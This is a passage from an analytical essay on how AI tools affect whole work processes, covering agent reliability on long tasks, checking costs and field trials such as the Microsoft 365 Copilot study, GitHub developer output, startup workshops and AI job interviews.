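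The last prediction was that people would use less AI where the suitable steps are scattered. The researchers counted each run of AI-suited steps as one task and every other step as its own task, then divided the number of tasks by the number of steps. In the four-step example, this index is 1 when the two kinds of step alternate and 0.75 when the AI-suited steps are adjacent. Among APQC processes with the same share of suitable steps, those with an index one standard deviation higher had a share of steps done by AI that was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O\*NET, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

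Demirer and colleagues think the effect shows up only in the APQC data because people recorded the order of those steps, whereas a language model guessed the order in O\*NET. That is plausible, although the APQC data are much weaker on where people use AI. The tests also find only correlations, and neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the controls miss. The data can't show whether anybody checked the work between two AI-done steps, or whether the chain saved time. The results support the idea that AI use clusters, but any estimate of how large the benefit is has to come from the paper's model.

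### When failures are not independent

The cost formula assumes that steps fail independently of one another. Recent studies of agents contradict this, but they disagree on whether the assumption overestimates or underestimates how often a whole run succeeds. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that as tasks get longer, agents' reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested two models and found that multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimated the success rate of the whole run.

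Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can overestimate or underestimate how often a long run succeeds, depending on where the rates come from. If an early mistake makes later ones more likely, rates measured on short tasks will be too optimistic for a long one. Rates averaged over complete long runs already include those later mistakes, so multiplying them counts the same breakdown several times and makes the estimate too low.

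The formula also assumes that the worker has a fresh chance of success with each retry. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives a reason to doubt this. METR repeatedly ran an agent based on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

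These two assumptions have opposite effects. The table shows the results for the chain of two easier steps, which takes 16 minutes by hand. In the right-hand column, the worker checks one attempt and does both steps herself if it failed.

| | A new attempt may succeed | A new attempt always fails again |
|---|---|---|
| The two steps fail independently | 12.2 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| The two steps always fail together | 8.6 minutes | 10.8 minutes |

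The chain is worthwhile in all four cases. If some files are too difficult for AI, both steps will tend to fail on the same files. That helps the chain, but retrying those files will be useless, which makes the chain less useful.

### What a final check can miss

A more serious problem is that the worker may accept a bad result. Suppose she misses one failed output in ten. When AI does only the third step of the first example, it is wrong 10% of the time, and about 1% of the outputs she accepts are wrong. The three-step chain fails on 74% of attempts, and about 22% of the outputs she accepts are wrong. Some of those errors will require rework later.

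A polished final product can make faults harder to see. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom redesign project given to AI. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to catch this. The center also built an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate across such projects at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%.

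Other kinds of checks may help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced where errors entered long agent runs. Three controls could have addressed most of them: an independent judge who reads evidence the agent did not use, requirements fixed at the start, and a comparison of the agent's beliefs with the state of the systems it works on. Resetting the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs. For onboarding, this suggests giving the reviewer the registration papers as well as the risk assessment.

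Software can also check the steps inside a chain. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a very long task into small steps and discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted, since these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. It found that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles. In the three-step example, if software caught every failure immediately and repeated the step, the worker would spend four minutes on a single check instead of 15.6 minutes. But software that detects badly formatted answers may still miss one that names the wrong owner.

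In regulated work, a firm may have to keep a human check in the middle whether or not it saves time. The time this adds depends on where the check falls. In the three-step example, a compulsory check after the second step raises the total only from 15.6 minutes to 16.7, but one after the first step brings it back to 35.4 because the firm can no longer avoid the 25 minutes. A bank that must have a person decide every watchlist match could still chain the steps before that decision, and might lose little time if the decision is quick.

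### How reliable agents are on long tasks

METR mainly measures agents by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Since May 2026, it has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure agents that score above 16 hours. Most of the tasks involve software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

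Records from actual work show less consistent results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents used by the company's own researchers completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. A run of steps can't be more reliable than its weakest step, so one such coding task would limit the whole run. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours (Fortune, 2026).

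The Remote Labor Index, the source of the bathroom project, tests agents on complete, paid freelance projects. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

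When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had measured 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model.

In the chain model, using AI saves human time if checking its work takes less than q times as long as doing the work by hand, where q is the probability that the AI completes the project successfully. This holds whether a failed project goes back to the AI or to a person.

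| Date | Best success rate | Longest check that still saves time on an 11.5-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 17 minutes |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 1.8 hours |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 4.7 hours |

In 2025, using AI for an architect's drawings was worth trying only if the client could judge them within 17 minutes, whereas now the client can spend up to half a day. Both figures assume the AI costs nothing, but the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, for work with a median value of $200.

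In the July results, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Success rates would have fallen if every hour of work had added the same risk of failure. The type of work mattered more than its length: AI could finish some coding that takes a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A firm will therefore learn more about how long a chain can be by testing its own steps than by counting them.

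Averages also hide differences that matter in a chain of steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency between repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, and an agent's ability to predict its own failures, and warns that more capable models are not automatically better at these. An agent that can predict when it is likely to be wrong can send those cases to a person, who then has fewer bad outputs to catch at the end. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole run, not just its result.

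Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most company processes. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. A client's file at a bank, by contrast, needs documents from outside the bank and decisions from several departments. AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, may be a closer comparison. In Anthropic's table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest AutomationBench score at 53.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%.

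## Experiments that gave individual workers an AI tool

The models in the last two sections predict that saving time on single steps often won't speed up the whole process. Experiments can show whether an assistant saves a worker time, and sometimes how much of the process speeds up as a result. Researchers usually give an AI tool to some workers but not to others and compare how the two groups work.

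### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook (email), Teams (video meetings) and Word (documents). It can summarise a long email exchange, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a meeting. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time and handed out at least 50 of them by lottery. For the next six months, the winners used Copilot as much or as little as they liked.

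Microsoft's records showed how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote.

| Per week | Before the trial | Effect on everyone offered Copilot | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
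| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |

Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the results in the bottom half of this table are not what a vendor would want.

### Being offered a tool and using it

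The two estimates differ because many people who got Copilot hardly used it. A tenth never opened it, and the average worker used it in 41% of the weeks. The smaller estimate compares everyone who won a licence with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. It is therefore the effect a firm can expect from handing out licences, about 1.3 hours per person, or 3% of a 40-hour week.

The larger estimate is for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Simply comparing them with everyone else would be misleading, since keen users may differ in other ways, such as how much email they get. The researchers instead used the lottery. In simplified form,

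effect on regular users = effect on everyone offered / extra share of regular users that the offer produced

The published figures imply that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. Dividing 1.29 hours by 0.36 gives roughly 3.6 hours saved per regular user. This calculation assumes that people who used Copilot less often saved no time. If they did save some, it wrongly counts that time as savings by regular users.

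The paper's 2026 update apparently defines a user more loosely. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial saved about two hours a week, while the estimate for everyone offered it was 1.4 hours. The estimate for everyone is safer to plan with because it has hardly changed since the earlier version, while the estimate for users is now much smaller.

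Both estimates also depend on what counts as time on email. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), counted only time with a message open. By that measure, workers without Copilot spent 2.8 hours a week on email, and a licence reduced this by 12 minutes. The later paper counts sessions, which end when a worker goes 15 minutes without opening an email. Sessions include time spent writing replies, but also any other work done between messages. A worker who opens an email every ten minutes all morning is counted as spending the whole morning on email. If Copilot helps her deal with her email in one sitting, her measured email time falls by hours even if she reads for just as long.

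So some of the 1.3 hours may have been less interrupted rather than freed. That is still useful, but a manager can't reassign that time to another task.

### Habits that need other people's agreement

Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. Copilot may have made meetings more useful, so people moved more of their work into them and used up any time they had saved. Or workers may have had trouble coordinating a change. A worker can reorganise her inbox alone, but she needs her colleagues to agree to shorten a weekly meeting, and the median participant had only one close colleague with a Copilot licence.

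The meeting data support the coordination explanation. If people had moved work into meetings, the mix of meetings should have changed, but it shifted little, and time in recurring meetings stayed the same. Workers with Copilot did become about half a percentage point more likely to arrive at meetings late or leave early, which a person can decide to do alone.

I find this plausible but not settled.

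The earlier report found that Copilot significantly reduced meeting time at as many firms as it significantly increased it, so the average of zero may reflect real changes that cancelled out. Dillon and colleagues also found no significant difference in how much people changed their habits between those with more licensed colleagues and those with fewer. But even in the half of the sample where more colleagues had licenses, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, which may be too few for a team to change how it meets.

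Copilot clearly shortened the time from first edit to finished document only when several people had contributed, which fits poorly with the distinction between solitary and shared habits. Such documents took 12 days on average, and regular users finished them about three days (25%) sooner. Documents that people wrote alone took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers may have used Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits and outstanding tasks. A document that passes between several people is a small process, and an individual tool seems to have sped it up without anyone redesigning it. The finding rests on 1,910 workers, so it needs to be replicated.

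Workers' use of Copilot ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm explains 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's earlier habits and less than 5% for the industry. Training and management could explain the differences between firms, but the researchers had no data on either. Users at firms with little Copilot use tended to use it in Outlook, while those at firms with heavy use tended to use it in Teams, perhaps because meeting summaries are more useful when colleagues use them too.

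The records don't show what workers did with any time they saved. The workers answered no more emails and completed no more documents, which is consistent with Danish records that show no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings.

### When one person does nearly the whole process

A study of customer support found a different result. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 workers who answered customers by chat. An assistant based on GPT-3, a much older model, suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore. With it, workers resolved about 15% more issues an hour. The 2023 version of the study, which Dillon and colleagues cite, put the gain at 14%. The company introduced the tool in stages instead of by lottery, so the result relies on comparing workers who got it earlier with those who got it later.

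A support worker often handles a problem from the customer's first message to its solution, without a compliance review afterward. The accelerated share p in Amdahl's formula is therefore close to 1, and most of the gain reaches the finished product. The company got more finished work per hour without changing the process. This contradicts the strict claim that gains come only from redesign, at least for work that one person can complete.

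As with faster onboarding at the bank, the gain may not increase the firm's profits. Some problems also need an engineer, and those still require handoffs.

### Individuals and teams at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) compared people working alone and in teams, with and without AI. According to Gradient Flow's *New Data Reveals Why Most Gen-AI Pilots Fail*, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real business problems, such as why consumers were slow to take up a product. Half of each group could use GPT-4 after an hour of training.

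Gradient Flow presents the result as AI-augmented individuals outperforming traditional teams, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues report only that individuals with AI matched teams without it. The teams paired a commercial specialist with one from research and development. Without AI, specialists tended to propose solutions typical of their own profession, whereas people with AI proposed more balanced ones.

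This comes closer to testing redesign than the Copilot trial does. If one person with AI can write a first proposal that used to take two departments, the firm could remove a handoff. At the investment firm, an analyst might draft a memo that covers the main legal risks before any lawyer sees it.

However, the experiment ended with written proposals. A colleague from another department may also attend a meeting because she has to approve the plan or carry it out, and a good draft doesn't replace her agreement. A lawyer, for example, would probably still want to read the contracts, so the firm might be able to skip a meeting but would still need the legal review.

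### What a comparison between colleagues leaves out

In the Copilot trial, workers with and without a licence belonged to the same firms, attended the same meetings and waited for the same approvals. This makes the comparison fair, because on average only the licence differs. It also means the trial could not have detected the benefit of a redesign. If a firm had abolished a weekly meeting, both groups would have stopped attending it, and the difference between them would have stayed at zero.

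Individual licences changed little in the trial beyond email and shared documents. People who favour redesign sometimes cite this result, and it does support half of their argument. But no firm in the trial had to redesign anything, so it provides no evidence that a redesign would have done better.

The comparison can also miss costs that fall on colleagues. If a licence holder starts sending long AI-written memos, like those that burdened the IT teams in the Anthropic interviews, colleagues without a licence spend more time on email. This widens the gap between the groups, so the colleagues' lost time appears in the results as a benefit of Copilot. The effect was probably small in the trial because each team had so few licences, but it could be large in a firm where everybody has an assistant.

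### From written code to released software

Software development leaves records at each stage, so researchers can track whether one worker's gain carries through to later stages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) does this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. Developers save their changes in labelled bundles called commits, submit them to a project as pull requests, and then package the project as a release for users.

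The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task in the background. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
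| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

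θ (theta) measures how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. The estimate of σ from the GitHub data is only 0.25. The next table shows the effect of this value when θ is 0.5.

| Increase in code | Next stage, σ = 0.25 | Next stage, σ = 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | Next stage, σ = 1 |
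|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 1.82 times | 3.16 times |
| Without limit | 1.26 times | 2 times | Without limit |

When σ is 0.25, doubling the amount of code gives most of the gain possible from adding code, because reviewers can't get through more of it.

In the model, tools also help more when they act late in the process. If two such stages follow the writing of code, doubling the code raises the first stage's output by 21% and the second's by 9%. Raising the first stage's output directly by 25% would raise the second's by 10%. Similarly, a tool that modestly helps the bank's compliance review could be worth more than one that extracts ownership data very quickly.

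The calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, a simplification that Demirer, Musolff and Yang acknowledge. If developers used the hours they saved to review each other's code, more of the gain would get through those stages.

### How much of the decline is real

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the study was not a randomised experiment. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI secretly. They also ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, which suggests the matching works. However, they estimate that autocomplete increased commits by about 40%, which is higher than the 26% gain in completed tasks that field experiments found for the same tool.

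The headline figures are averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Less active developers gained more from AI, so total output probably rose by less than the figures in the table.

Differences between the developers in each estimate could also exaggerate the decline in gains from commits to releases. The estimate for releases includes only developers who had made one in the weeks before adoption, and only about a tenth of those who adopted background agents had. If these were mostly active developers, who gain less from AI at every stage, their smaller gains would explain part of the decline.

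Counting releases can also miss a large increase in what a firm delivers to its customers. A team that publishes a new version every month makes 12 releases a year, whether each contains three improvements or 30.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined the number and use of new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. A larger share of new apps now fails to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

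*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) attributes the GitHub results to a bottleneck that moves to later stages as writing code gets faster. This is plausible, even if the true decline is smaller than the figures suggest, because He and colleagues found that reviewers were overloaded. Some of the extra code may also create work later. In a 2025 study cited in the same paper, organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less reliably. According to research reviewed in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), developers worked faster at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way.

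The GitHub data cover activity in public projects, and the marketplace data exclude software that firms write for internal use. They therefore provide little evidence of how much is lost between an analyst's draft and an opened account.

### Newer models and the trouble with newer trials

Most of these results come from old models. The support workers used GPT-3, the Procter & Gamble professionals used GPT-4, and the Copilot trial ended in October 2024. The GitHub study is more recent. Its adopters started using agents as late as December 2025, and it follows their work until March 2026.

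Since the Copilot trial, many users have gone from asking for help with an email to delegating whole tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of organisational users of OpenAI's products used Codex in a four-week period in mid-2026, and that Codex produced 63.3% of the text and code those users generated. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours grew almost tenfold. The 1.3 hours saved on email is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent could save.

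Measuring the current effect has become harder. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them faster. When METR tried to update that result, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded in February that its new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, since the people who refuse may be those who gain most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they spent on each task. After talking to participants, METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in 2026 than it did before.

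A trial of process redesign could avoid the first of these problems, because nobody would have to give up the AI tool. Researchers could let both groups use AI and vary only how each group organises its work around it, as in the startup experiment in the next section.

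## Experiments that changed how firms organise work around AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a trial with 515 fast-growing startups in an online training programme. Every startup received the same AI models, about $25,000 in credits and software, and a three-hour technical class each week. The programme differed between startups mainly in a weekly one-hour workshop. According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, 260 startups studied general business practice, such as how to define an ideal customer, while the other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI.

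Kim and colleagues wanted to test what they call the *mapping problem*, the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. General-purpose tools don't come with a list of their best uses, so people try them on whatever is in front of them. The bank's onboarding analyst can easily see that an assistant would help her write risk assessments. Because someone else asks clients for their documents, she is less likely to notice that sending clients daily reminders would take more days off the process.

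Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of the companies studied by startups in the experiment's treatment group. FazeShift automates the collection of unpaid invoices, which normally takes eight steps, with clerks copying data between spreadsheets, accounting software and a bank's website. Its AI copies the data, matches the payments and writes the emails, and people handle only the exceptions. At Gamma, one product manager can release features that used to need a whole team, but the company had to add a step to test the quality of the AI's output. Ryz Labs has several AI tools build the same product idea at once, then tests the best version with a user. Ranger first sold software testing as a manual service and then automated the routine parts, which let it delay raising money from investors.

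### What changed in the startups

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (8.8 instead of 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Paying customers | 18% more likely to gain them |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Most of the data came from founders' weekly progress reports. Two people independently checked each reported use of AI, removed duplicates and asked a third to settle disagreements. These checks catch invalid entries, but founders who had just spent an hour hearing about uses of AI may also have been more likely to report them. thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, found that one counted use was drafting an application to a startup programme, which does little to change how a firm produces anything.

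The extra tasks were almost all internal, such as building products and financial models. Founders had no more sales calls or investor meetings than before. The researchers did not measure how well the startups did the tasks. thinkingaides worries about a startup that used an AI agent to plan clinical trials with no expert to check the plans, because an error in them might not surface within ten weeks.

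The capital figure measures what founders expected to raise, not what they spent. It may also have little to do with efficiency. Ranger's story taught the treated founders that a company can wait before raising money, and some may have followed that advice.

*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan Kim and colleagues registered as the trial began, lists three primary outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. Having customers was one part of the index. Revenue, tasks and demand for capital were secondary outcomes. The revenue result may well be right, but it was one of many the researchers could have found, so it deserves less confidence than a result for a primary outcome. The paper appeared in March 2026, too early to include six-month survival.

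### How a few startups can double the average

Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups by revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that in one group of 100 startups, 90 earn $1,000 each and ten earn $10,000 each, for a total of $190,000. In a second group of 100, 90 also earn $1,000 each, but the top ten earn $27,100 each. The second group's total is $361,000, or 1.9 times as much, even though nine in ten startups earn the same in both groups.

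The real results were less extreme, since more of the treated startups gained customers. Still, a tenth of the treated group is only about 25 companies, so the size of the revenue effect depends heavily on a few of them. A founder could not have known in advance whether her company would be one of those few. According to thinkingaides, startups that began further ahead or had technical founders did not gain more from the workshops.

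Buteau also estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Compounding this over the 2.7 extra uses multiplies revenue by 1.26^2.7, or about 1.87, so the estimate is largely the main result expressed per use. The estimate is valid only if the workshops affected revenue solely through the number of uses. That would not hold if, for example, a founder raised her prices after hearing about Ranger.

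The workshops may also have worked by changing what the startups sold. According to the registered plan, they encouraged founders to build AI into their products as well as to rethink production. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that built a chain of AI steps for classification, compliance checks and bid pricing, and went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers during the programme. In a company that young, the product and the process can be nearly the same thing, whereas a bank that reorganises its onboarding still sells the same accounts.

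### AI advice without the examples

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in Kenya that gave some entrepreneurs an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit, even though the owner of a small business can reorganise it without asking anyone.

Results differed between strong and weak businesses, which the average did not show. Businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups of owners chose different parts of the advice to follow, though they seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice.

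The Kenyan businesses differed from the startups in too many ways for a direct comparison, and they used an older model. But the Kenyan trial suggests that access to AI and the freedom to reorganise are not enough, because the owner also has to recognise a good idea. Perhaps the startup workshops helped by showing founders arrangements that had already worked elsewhere, so they didn't have to judge untested advice. This is a guess, because no trial arm gave startups AI-written suggestions instead of the case studies.

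### Would the result hold in a large firm?

The median startup in the trial had four people. Only 55.3% had customers at the start, so many of the others were working out how to serve customers for the first time and had no existing process to redesign. They needed no compliance department's approval and had few old systems to connect. Kim and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to established firms.

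The mapping problem could be worse for a large firm. No single person at the bank does all eight steps of onboarding, so nobody may notice that the longest wait comes between two departments. Learning about other firms' processes could therefore help the bank more than it helped a four-person startup. But the person who learned about them would have less power to act. A client manager who attended the same workshops would still have to persuade the compliance officer, the lawyers and whoever maintains the account system.

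The researchers varied which startups received information, and each startup then decided what to change. Some treated startups may have reorganised nothing and just found more uses for an assistant, while some in the control group may have reorganised without any prompting. The factor of 1.9 is therefore the effect of attending the workshops. People often cite the trial for the effect of redesigning work, which could be larger or smaller. Every startup had AI, so the trial also cannot show that tools alone achieved nothing; the control group might have earned far less without them.

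The trial shows that, at least for startups, access and technical training are not all that matters. Both groups had the same amount of each, but an hour a week of examples still changed how many startups found customers.

### When AI conducts the job interview

Other experiments have assigned a specific change to a process. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening spoke to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or whichever of the two they preferred. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter then reviewed every applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

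The main results compare applications that went directly to a human interviewer with those that went directly to an AI interviewer, 53,660 in total according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Of the applicants interviewed by a person, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Recruiters at the company had mostly expected the AI to do worse.

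The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* found no decline in the productivity of the people hired, which suggests that the increase in offers did not come from lower standards. Recruiters did give AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, even though these applicants did slightly worse on the language test. AI interviews covered more of the required topics on average, which may have given recruiters better evidence for their decisions. However, 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews ran into technical problems.

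The company changed only one stage, and the result improved. The speed of the whole process is a separate question. The table gives the median times for successful applicants who interviewed remotely. The medians for the separate stages do not add up exactly to the median for the whole process.

| Stage | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Application to interview | 0.32 days | 0.51 days |
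| Interview to offer decision | 6.69 days | 2.58 days |
| Offer decision to first day of work | 12 days | 12 days |
| Whole process | 22 days | 19 days |

The AI interviewer was available at any hour, which shortened the time before the interview by about four and a half hours. The offer decision then took four days longer. Jabarian and Henkel think recruiters needed more time because they had not spoken to the applicant themselves. The difference in total time is only marginally significant, but one would expect it when a faster step feeds a busy reviewer's queue.

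The trial may understate how quickly a company could hire with the AI in full use. Many recruiters reviewed both kinds of interview, so any time the AI saved could have shortened the wait for both groups of applicants, and a comparison between the groups would miss this. A company that gave all its interviews to the AI could have recruiters spend the saved time on reviews, a modest redesign that is probably necessary if the aim is to hire faster.

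Whether AI interviews save money depends on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a person costs $2.48 in a low-wage market like the one they studied and $6.37 in a high-wage one, compared with $1.30 to $3.03 for the AI. If setting up the AI costs $10,000, the cheapest version pays for itself after 8,475 interviews in the low-wage market and 1,972 in the high-wage one. The most expensive version never pays for itself in the low-wage market. These estimates exclude the cost of the longer wait for a decision. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

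In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs that a firm fills in large numbers. He and Henkel also cite work by Choi and colleagues, who found AI less effective than people at debt-collection calls. Unlike an applicant, who usually wants to answer the interviewer's questions, a debtor may need persuading.

### Seven trials at an online retailer

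*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials at a large online shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. In each, the platform added generative AI to one process and kept prices and everything else the same.

| Process | What happened without the AI | Customers or products in the trial | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
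| Questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | 44,614 | Sales up 16.3% |
| Product search | Basic translation of the customer's words | 1.8 million | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Written by people, or missing | 4.8 million | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages | Standard messages written by people | 13.7 million | No clear change in sales |
| Titles of Google adverts | Written by sellers | 1.2 million | No clear change in sales |
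| Disputed card payments | Outsourced staff, mostly using templates | About 30,000 | 15% higher success rate |
| Live chat with support staff | English only | About 200,000 | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

Fang and colleagues attribute the differences to what the AI replaced. The chatbot had the largest effect because the platform had no staff to spare for questions before a purchase. In a further comparison, the chatbot served customers about as well as human agents did. Customers spent the most when the chatbot could pass difficult questions to a person. They spent 11.5% more than customers served only by people, although this estimate is only weakly significant.

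So AI may be most valuable where a firm has been leaving work undone. The chatbot counts as a redesign under the earlier definition, since it added a step to the process. But the change was easy because nobody else had to work differently. The bank might find a similar use for AI in checks it would like to run on every client but can afford to run only on the riskiest.

The search and description results fit the common explanation less well. The gains of 2% or 3% are smaller than the 15% in the customer-support study, but they are gains in sales, which are much closer to company results than time saved on a task. The platform achieved them without reorganising anything. In these cases the AI's output went straight to the customer, with no reviewer or other department to delay it. Fang and colleagues estimated the combined value of the four applications that seemed to raise sales at about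 $5 per customer per year. One of the researchers worked for the platform at the time, and two others were its consultants.

Of the seven trials, the one on disputed payments is the closest to a bank's or insurer's work. Contesting a dispute means collecting evidence and writing a defence, and sellers had been leaving more than half of these disputes unanswered. For this trial and one other, the platform supplied only its own analysis and did not say whether the result was statistically significant. Someone outside the firm decides who wins each dispute, so an error shows up soon, whereas an onboarding file with the wrong owner can stay in a bank's records for years.

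### When workers hand over a whole task

Managers at the recruitment company and the retailer decided which work the AI would do. Workers who decide for themselves may give the AI too much. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired freelancers to do 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data or designing a company's web page, and recorded their screens. Three people did each task, using any tools they liked.

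Most people who used AI asked it for help with particular steps. They worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, and their sequence of steps hardly changed. Others had AI do the whole task and were 17.7% slower. They spent their time reviewing and repairing what the AI had made.

These two figures are weak evidence against rebuilding work around agents, though people sometimes cite them for that purpose. AI appeared in 24.5% of the 48 recorded sessions, which is about 12, and a quarter of those users handed over the whole task, so the slowdown comes from about three people. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those who handed everything over knew less about the work to begin with. No one redesigned a process, either. Each freelancer worked alone, so there were no handoffs to remove or queues to shorten.

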